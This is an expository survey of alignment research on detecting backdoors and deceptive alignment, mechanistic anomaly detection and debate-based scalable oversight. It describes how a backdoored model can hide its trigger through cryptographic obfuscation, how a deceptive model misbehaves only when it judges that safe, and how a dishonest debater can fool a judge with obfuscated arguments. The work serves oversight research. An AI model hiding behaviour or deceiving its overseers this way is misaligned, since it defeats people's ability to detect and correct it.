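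Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win at least 99% of the time. The defender rejects any input that lands in a leaf reached by at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, which is a leaf at depth 17 or more. A random input rarely lands in such a leaf, because even 1,000 of them would cover at most 1% of all inputs.

The trigger is also a random input relative to f, so it probably reaches a shallow leaf of f. If it reached a shallow leaf of f\* as well, then f and f\* would disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which would be more than 1 in 10 billion inputs. If ε is smaller than that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf of f\*, and the defender catches it.

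This check is far faster than learning the tree, and the defender never runs the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computes its output.

### Circuits that can hide their triggers

Assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits of polynomial size, whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such a method in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

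The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The original function f is an obfuscated circuit that contains this key. After learning the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key, producing a new key that gives the correct output for every other input but reveals nothing about the correct output for the trigger. The attacker then builds and obfuscates an altered circuit f\*, which contains the punctured key and a fixed instruction to give the wrong output on the trigger.

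We can see why this works by comparing f and f\* with an intermediate circuit that contains the punctured key and a fixed instruction to give the correct output on the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscation prevents an efficient defender from telling the two apart. It differs from f\* by one bit, and without the original key the correct bit looks as random as the wrong one. An efficient defender who could distinguish f from f\* would therefore have broken either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function.

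The altered circuit misbehaves on just one input. The earlier theorem implies that a defender with unlimited time has less than a 1 in 10^22 chance of losing when the function has 100 sensors and a VC dimension of a million. The limit on the circuit's size makes the trigger detectable in principle, but detecting it would take too long.

A size limit loose enough to allow general programs therefore gives no efficient defence in the worst case, because those programs can use cryptography to hide the trigger. A tighter limit might help, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits with very few layers, equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size, are efficiently defendable. No efficient algorithm can learn this class if a certain problem in number theory is hard.

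Thomas Read found an example showing that a defender can't protect a formula just by looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs. In his example, f outputs 1 when the last two sensors both read 1. The altered formula also outputs 1 on a single trigger input, where every sensor except the last reads 1. The obvious way to write the altered formula includes a part that is almost never active, but Read rewrote it so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A defender would have to simplify the formula before looking for anything unusual.

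Extra information could also make defence feasible. A defender with the original key could compute the correct output and compare it with the circuit's. Similarly, an overseer who can observe a model's training may be able to detect behaviour hidden in the finished model.

### What the game leaves out

A deceptively aligned model has the same structure as a function with a backdoor. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one and D is the distribution of training data.

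The Alignment Research Center argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d in this case. If developers use training data in proportion to the number of parameters, they would see more frequent misbehaviour during training and correct it. With ε this small, the theorem would imply that a defender with enough time could catch the misbehaviour.

In the game, an adversary chooses a function to fool a particular defender. Ordinary training does not, so the game is too pessimistic in one respect. Training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. But trained networks are hard to understand, so they may still contain a trigger that is hard to find, even without a formal proof that it is.

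In another respect the game is too optimistic, because its trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model misbehaves when it reasons that doing so is safe. The voting defence relies on samples that miss a random trigger, and it replaces the suspect model with newly trained ones. If training produced a deceptive model the first time, it may do so again, and all the new models might misbehave in the same situation. Other ways of finding a more "normal" function have a similar weakness if training favours goal-directed reasoning.

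Christiano and colleagues see more promise in mechanistic defences, though they have few examples so far. A detector that could recognise the part of a model computing whether the model is in training should still work when the trigger is not random. The Alignment Research Center also suggests changing the rules of the game between attacker and defender, for instance by limiting the attacker's computing power or letting the defender see a record of the attacker's computation.

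### Asking whether a prediction has the usual cause

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the same idea to the SmartVault. The owner collects cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. For a new plan, a detector then checks whether the predictor outputs the same picture for the same reason. The detector only has to identify when something different is producing the picture, whereas a reporter has to answer questions about the room.

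Suppose successive video frames of a diamond usually look alike because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames, the frames still look alike, but only because the robber designed the fake to match. An ordinary outlier detector might miss the theft because the input need not look unusual, and it might also flag a harmless plan just because it is unfamiliar.

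Mechanistic anomaly detection could also apply to deceptive alignment. During training, a deceptive predictor's forecasts depend on its beliefs about what the videos will show, but once it starts to mislead people, the forecasts depend on what would be useful for people to believe. If a detector flagged this change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. That would not be enough if one bad answer, or even a temporary shutdown, could cause a catastrophe.

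It is unclear how broadly to define "the usual reason". If the definition is too narrow, the detector will raise a false alarm whenever a robber brings a new kind of drill and the vault responds in a new way. If it is too broad, it may also cover the betrayal, since one could say that a deceptive model always acts for the same reason, which is to serve its goal.

An efficient detector may not always exist. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, Fermat's test picks a random number a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and so do a few other numbers, including 561 (3 × 11 × 17). 561 passes for every a because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

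A search for a prime with some rare property could therefore find one of these impostors, just as a search for plans that make the diamond look safe could find sensor tampering. Mathematicians now have fast tests that distinguish primes from impostors, but for many years they had only the weaker test. Training might likewise find a good predictor but be unable to find the detector that should go with it.

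Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. If it is false, training an honest reporter may not help either, because an efficient one may not exist. Developers would then have to rely on some other property of tampering, or make the sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the task properly is easier.

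### Tests on language models and progress on explanations

In the earlier experiment with models that answered correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob", an anomaly detector may have succeeded partly by recognising the names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder by using 16 names for each type of character. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the 12 other names of each type. With this change, one standard detector did worse or no better on every subject except one.

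Detection worked better on Mistral 7B than on Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that measured how far a model's activations were from their normal range had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. When the researchers also gave detectors unlabelled examples from the test set, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Detection was usually very good on arithmetic. On Llama, the average across detectors was close to chance for questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned to treat the two types of character differently. Low scores on three other subjects are less informative because Llama had not learned the difference there.

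Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Even the good scores are hard to interpret. On Mistral, the distance-based detector separated the characters slightly better when both gave the same answer (0.83) than when they disagreed (0.79). It may have detected that the model was using a faulty rule that happened to give the right answer, or it may have detected only the type of character and nothing about the reasoning.

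These detectors also need trusted data for comparison. Johnston and colleagues could supply this data because they had created the faulty behaviour themselves. The owner of the SmartVault would need a set of cases free of all tampering, even kinds that nobody understands.

The Alignment Research Center's work has moved towards the explanations that such detectors would need. Its *AlgZoo* defines an explanation of a trained model as a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, meaning an estimate worked out from the model's structure instead of test runs. The center's *Competing with sampling* adds that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. Such explanations could help detect triggers, because a million random tests would probably miss behaviour that occurs once in 10 billion inputs.

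Early results are mixed. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes tests on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internal structure estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than simple random sampling, but sophisticated methods that only ran the models did better still. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that an estimate made without running the network can beat random sampling for wide, untrained networks of a simple type with random parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, since the work has yet to be extended to trained networks.

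Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that the researchers will learn this within 6 to 12 months.

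## Debate against a liar with more computing power

An overseer who cannot explain how a predictor works can still reward a second AI system for finding faults in its answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game in which two AI systems receive a question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to show the judge the other's faults.

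The debaters can be two copies of one model that learns by playing against itself. Nobody assigns either copy to lie, and both may give the same answer. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without running the debate, because training should have taught the model to open with answers it can defend.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and the season, but the debate follows a single line of disagreement. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she concedes that her first answer was not the best, and she loses.

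The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, and they ran a first test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could identify 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, so the test is weak evidence about arguments in words, where a liar can make things up.

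### What a judge can decide with help

Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which questions it can settle with different kinds of help.

| Help the judge receives | Questions the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can work out quickly (the class P) | Is this number prime? |
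| One adviser's answer | Those with an answer it can check quickly (NP) | Does this number have a factor below a given limit? |
| An answer and one objection | Those where a good answer survives every possible objection | Is this the best of a vast number of destinations? |
| A debate with many turns | Those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) | Can the first player force a win in Go within a fixed number of moves? |

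A second adviser helps most when the judge wants to confirm that something is absent, which a single adviser may have no short way to prove. In a debate, the judge can accept that a plan has no hidden flaws if an opponent would gain by naming one but doesn't.

Counting primes shows how a long debate works. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers have at most 100 digits, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number remains, after about 333 rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that last number is prime.

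The debaters need far more computing power. They would need about 10^50 steps to give true counts or recognise false ones, using the best method Irving and colleagues cite. The PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues do not expect trained models to reach it.

In theory, a single adviser who answers a series of random questions can also convince a judge of anything in PSPACE. But that proof requires an exact mathematical definition of every step, so it fails when some steps depend on a person's opinion. Debate still works in that case. However, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), it assumes that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. The paper shows that a single adviser can be enough if the final result would stay the same despite a small share of wrong answers from people, because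 the judge can then check a sample of the answers instead of all of them.

### Physics debates between people

*Writeup* describes a test of debate that Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran in late 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from a book of short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and stood in for a highly capable model. One honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

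Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from their weakest points. The team therefore made each side break its argument into a few short claims. Each later round covered one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

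Narrow claims made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement increases only if "iceberg" means the ice alone, but a spill would follow from that increase only if the word includes the air. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which claim the honest debater attacked.

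The team's solution was cross-examination, in which the honest side may question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a given statement. The copy has no information about which claim will be attacked, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is convenient. Since nobody can copy a person, human debaters could instead go back and replay part of the debate when an opponent's definition surprised them. In the idealised theory, cross-examination lets debaters with unlimited computing power solve problems beyond PSPACE.

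Uncertain claims needed a different scoring rule. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the liar gives it 99.99%, the liar's estimate looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored the accuracy of the probabilities over many claims instead of counting wins. Debaters also had to give up a few points to choose the next claim, so a liar could not keep returning to the same question.

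The researchers relied mainly on quick trials among themselves, so this work is better evidence of how debate can fail than of how often it fails.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls it the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find it with a reasonable amount of effort.

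To defend a false claim F, a liar can pick a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A is true" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, but the second is true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The liar can split each assertion into two in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. If nobody knows whether the chosen statements are true, the honest side has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

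Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Judges could not just distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side. Even that may not be enough for a long argument, because a judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are correct.

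According to a reply to a reader's question, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It is therefore unclear how common such arguments are outside physics, or how easily a model would learn to produce them.

### Ten ranges and one hidden factor

Factoring makes the odds easy to calculate. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two different secret primes of 300 digits each. A quick test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. Every composite number has a factor greater than 1 that is no larger than its square root, so both debaters know that the claim "this number has no such factor" is false.

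The liar defends the claim by cutting the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and asserting that each range contains no factor. Nine of these assertions are true. The honest debater has to challenge the tenth but cannot tell which it is, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. If each range is equally likely to hide the factor, the honest debater picks the right one with probability 1/10. The liar then cuts the chosen range into ten again. The chance that the factor is still in the range under discussion after k rounds is

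(1/10)^k.

| Rounds | Chance of still being on the factor's trail | Debates needed for an even chance of staying on it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 700 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | About 700,000 |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | About 700 billion |

Even the debates in the last column would not expose the error. After six rounds, each range still contains around 10^294 numbers, far too many for the judge to search. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, and the chance that it is the factor is about 1 in 10^300. A fine for exposed lies, like the one Saunders proposed for plagiarism, would therefore have to be about 10^300 times the reward for lying.

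A debater with unlimited computing power could factor the number and point to the right range every time. Limiting both debaters' computing power therefore removes the honest debater's advantage, and the liar can exploit this without having more computing power than the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater can argue that the number is composite by proving that the test works. The liar can reply that some step in the proof must be wrong, without knowing which. But the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in this proof would be much easier to find than a secret factor, so the liar's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because the honest and dishonest versions looked alike.

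They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify within those limits. The class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is similar to NP except that the judge can use random numbers to check a written proof.

### A guarantee for an honest debater with limited time

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument, so that the opponent could quote an unsupported passage from it. The reply was that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a guarantee for a similar arrangement.

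They consider a computation with T steps. Some steps follow fixed rules, while others require a human judgment, such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict these judgments from what they have learned about people, and only the judge consults an actual person. The simplest version has three steps:

1. One debater writes down the result of every step in the computation.
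2. The other points to a step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier results on which it depends and asking a person if necessary.

The first debater wins if the step is correct, and the second wins if it is not. The theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win from either side with computation proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T, and this version needs at most one. For a computation of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times as much work as the computation itself, apart from a constant factor.

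The judge also has little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge using this method reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For a million gates, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed gate and three give its output and two inputs.

Suppose the correct result is "no", but the liar writes a record that ends in "yes". The computation has only one correct record, so the liar's version must contain a step that does not follow from the ones before it. Even with unlimited computing power, the liar cannot avoid this error and can only choose where to put it. The honest debater can always find it by running the same T steps and comparing the two records line by line. The first line that differs is an error, because every line before it is correct. If the honest debater writes the record instead,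 every step the liar can challenge is correct.

In the factoring debate, the liar chose how to divide the question, and neither debater could work out which assertion was false. Here, both debaters start from an agreed computation that the honest debater can carry out. If that computation is the quick test for composite numbers, the liar cannot win by splitting the range.

The guarantee also covers cases where a debater has to propose a solution. The debater writes down the solution and an argument for it, and the agreed computation checks both. If no valid solution exists, every proposal fails this check, and an honest opponent can find a mistake in any record that shows a proposal passing, even if the opponent can't find solutions itself.

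### When people give different answers

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgments as random. Irving and colleagues left this case open in 2018 because a liar could choose a series of answers that were each plausible but together led to a very unlikely result.

To prevent this, the first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes. Separate copies of the two debaters then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer goes into the record. If one number is random, the debater whose copy supplied the other cannot control the outcome. For example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning might say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent disputes this figure, the judge asks many people the question and compares their answers with the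 figure.

In this version, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The guarantee depends on how sensitive the result is to small errors in the probabilities. If K is the most percentage points by which the probability of the final result can change when every probability changes by at most one point, the number of human judgments grows in proportion to K². This number still does not depend on T, but it may be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol collects 192 × 150² × ln 100 (about 20 million) answers to the disputed question. A version designed for practical use might need far fewer.

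Some computations are so fragile that K grows in proportion to T. The judge would then need more human judgments than the computation has steps, so debate would save no human effort. Under the theorem, debate saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps.

### Questions without a record that people could check

Both versions require a step-by-step computation that people could check from beginning to end if they had enough time. A long contract can meet this condition because lawyers could examine every clause, and the caffeine review can meet it because people could assess every study.

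Experts know many things that they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will become messy while another will be cleaner. The feeling may be reliable even though the physicist cannot justify it step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A predictor that has learned patterns from a great deal of data may also give reliable answers that it cannot break down into checkable steps.

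The theorem also takes people's judgments as the standard of correctness. If most people would mistake a fake diamond for a real one, an honest debater has to predict that mistake and write it into the record. Debate then rewards the same answer the human simulator would give, unless some other step in the computation exposes the fake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where judges are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

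*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers predictors whose reasoning has a checkable version that is too long to write down. A standard assumption in computer science implies that people could perform any of an AI's computations with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But that increase can be enormous. If an AI takes a million steps and each expands into a million steps that people can judge, the full record has a trillion steps.

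A limit on the predictor can help here, but it has to apply to running time rather than description length. Suppose the debaters can write at most a billion steps, and the checkable version of a computation always has the square of the original number of steps. A predictor that takes at most about 31,000 steps then stays within the guarantee. If each step expanded into only ten, the limit could be 100 million.

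Expanding only the disputed step may not avoid the limit. In the example with a trillion steps, the first debater would write a million AI-level steps, the opponent would pick one, and the first debater would expand it into a million more, for a total of only two million. But the AI-level record may contain assertions that neither debater can verify, as in the factoring debate. If so, the honest debater would again not know which step to pick and might have to check all trillion.

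The honest debater could respond by testing whether the liar can do what its argument requires. To do this, the honest debater would multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the liar which ranges contain a factor of the product. The copy should be unable to tell this number from the original. If the copy claims to know and is wrong, the honest debater can prove the error by revealing the primes.

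This fails for problems in which nobody can plant a solution in advance. In some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, for instance, even the person who sets the puzzle has no efficient way to create one with a known answer. The copy might also answer "I don't know", and the judge would then need a reason to think that the two problems were equally hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead changes the second debater's task so that it no longer has to find the error.

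## Prover-estimator debate and the protocols that followed

The honest side loses the factoring debate because it has to say which range contains the factor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes that requirement by giving the two debaters different roles. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, so Bob wins if neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument.

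### A debate about probabilities

A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. Alice gains if what it implies for the claim differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
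5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the chosen one directly, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose the debate has d levels of splitting, with k counting down from d to 0. Alice's payoff at level k is

r^k × s × (result − Bob's earlier probability),

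where the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. She also gets an opening reward of r^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The number r is less than 1, so the stakes rise with every round. If Bob lies for a while and is then inconsistent, Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

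For example, suppose Alice correctly tells the engineers at the chemical plant that a tank is safe. She offers three genuine signs of normal pressure, any two of which would be enough. With one level of splitting and r = ½, the opening reward is ¼, the consistency check has a weight of ½ and the human check has a weight of 1. Alice's average payoffs against three versions of Bob are as follows.

| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human check | Alice's total |
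|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim and for each sign | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% for the claim, then 100% for each sign | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40% for the claim, then 60% for each sign | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the last row, Bob keeps his story consistent by saying that two of the three signs are false 60% of the time, with each pair equally likely. This implies that each sign is false 40% of the time. A person then checks one sign and finds it true. Bob loses 0.40 as a result, and he does best by telling the truth.

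### Arguments that survive small errors

Honesty is Bob's best reply here because Alice's argument has some redundancy, which the paper calls ρ-stability. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error, however the errors are correlated. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

The paper's example of a stable argument is a review of studies on a drug. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that the drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies do. Bob would have to reverse ten of the 40 to overturn the conclusion. If he picks the ten at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to fail. No other pattern of errors makes the conclusion more likely to fail relative to the chance of error in each study, so ρ is 4. An error of one percentage point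 on each study can therefore raise the chance that the conclusion is wrong by at most four percentage points.

A proof with ten necessary steps is much less stable. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His estimates then give each step a 90% chance of being right but imply that the conclusion is certainly false. An error of 10% in each step has become an error of 100% in the conclusion, so ρ is 10. If the plant debate used this argument and kept r at ½, Bob could open with 0% and Alice would get only 0.10, from the human check. Bob would gain by lying even though Alice was right and could prove it.

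Developers could accommodate such arguments by setting ρ to 10, but an honest prover's guaranteed payoff then becomes very small. With ten levels of splitting, it is 1/ρ^11, which is about 1 in 2,000 if ρ is 2 and 1 in 100 billion if ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows similarly, from roughly a thousand to ten billion. Splitting the ten steps into pairs does not avoid the problem, because the debate then needs more levels.

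The first version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three further authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

### The guarantee and the estimator's workload

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose right answer, whichever it is, has a proof that people could check with enough time. It includes a separate guarantee for each side.

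An honest prover needs to know the answer to every subclaim in her argument, and the argument has to be ρ-stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, she can secure an average payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, however powerful the estimator is. She needs only one stable argument per question, even if many unstable ones exist.

For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator who keeps her average payoff to at most

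(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator does more work. In the plant debate, an honest prover can earn 0.25 per question, whereas one who lies about a fifth of the questions gets at most 0.20 + η. This half of the theorem does not require stability. If all the prover's arguments are unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still does not reward a false one on average.

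Together, the two halves imply that a prover who does as well as she can against a well-adapted estimator answers nearly all questions correctly. Developers could check whether training had worked by comparing the prover's average payoff with the known threshold. But the result holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

The estimator's workload is at most of the order of

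q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

operations, where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question in bits. Each operation may consult the prover's own strategy. The formula does not depend on how hard the subclaims are, which is the improvement over the factoring debate.

The paper describes the two sides' effort as comparable, but its upper bound on the estimator's computation can be large. With three subclaims per split, one level and a margin of 0.025, the bound is about 2.5 million operations for each bit of the question, up to a constant factor. Using ten subclaims per split instead of three would multiply this by about seven million. A trained estimator might need far less.

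### Why Bob only has to match Alice's tests

The factoring debate shows why Bob does not need to know the factor. He knows the number is composite, so he gives Alice's main claim a probability of 0%. For each of the ten ranges, he gives her claim that it contains no factor a probability of 90%.

Alice must now pick a range and say whether 90% is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better. If she splits the range into ten again, Bob gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor, and she is no better off.

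Nine of the claims are certain and one is false. Bob's probabilities don't have to match this, but they have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them apart from the truth. If she had made the number by multiplying two primes of her own, she would know which range has the factor. She could then pick that range, say "too high" and gain 0.9, so Bob would need her knowledge too.

The proof handles this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely, then searches for a test based on Alice's strategy that distinguishes his estimates from the truth on average. If one exists, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove the difference and searches again. Each adjustment makes enough progress that the process must stop after a limited number of rounds. Nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true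 answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but finding him is left to training.

A limit on the predictor therefore works differently here than in the smallest-circuit and SmartVault arguments. The prover can be very large if the estimator has access to the prover's knowledge and can do somewhat more computation than the prover. Two copies of one model may meet this condition. A small prover could still be dangerous if it had learned something the estimator had not. In discussing the result, its authors accepted that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator could not defend against.

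### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, was impressed by the technical work but argued that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for debate. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so she thought the difficulty was recognising the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved the original examples.

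The physics debates support her point, since the honest arguments in them were also long. If every claim in a long argument is necessary, the argument is too unstable for an honest prover to earn much reward.

The paper largely agrees with her on this. It claims to mitigate the problem, and it states that the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when the decomposition is unstable. It also defends the stability requirement, arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. It presents the protocol as real progress because it does not reward dishonest arguments, whereas earlier protocols of this kind could reward them. The disagreement is mostly about which half of the problem matters more, and that depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has established.

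One hope in the paper is that arguments fall into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but a computer can check a formal proof of them. Scientific claims often rest on many pieces of evidence, so they may be stable enough to debate. Barnes mentions two other possibilities, that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice and that a better protocol could recognise when the debaters have a quick way to tell which step is wrong. She adds that even the better protocol might miss things that a model has learned but cannot support with an argument humans can understand.

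The paper leaves tests on language models as an open question but makes suggestions for them. Developers could get the estimator's probabilities from those the model assigns to possible next words, or by sampling its answer repeatedly. They could also update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator that has adapted to it.

Each question in one proposed data set would be whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. This would test whether people can find stable arguments for judgments that rest on expertise.

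### Questioning a model that cannot remember

Prover-estimator debate depends on an estimator who can keep up with the prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses no opponent and relies instead on the overseer's control of the machine that runs the model. The overseer can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question, which the model answers with no memory of the first. Cross-examination in the physics debates rested on a similar idea.

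Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. A full check would require a great many human judgments about individual passages. Their protocol replaces it with the following steps:

1. The model carries out the whole computation and records every step, including the answer it expects from a person wherever the computation calls for a human judgment.
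2. It converts the record into a longer code in which any two different records differ in many places. It keeps this code and does not send it.
3. The overseer saves the model's state and asks for one symbol of the code at a time, restoring the state before each question.
4. From a small number of symbols, the overseer tests whether the record follows the rules of the computation and leads to the claimed result.
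5. The overseer picks some of the recorded human judgments at random and asks people whether they are right.

Rewinding the model to the saved state before each question prevents it from adapting its answers to earlier questions. Each answer depends only on that state and the current question, as if the overseer were looking up symbols in a finished document.

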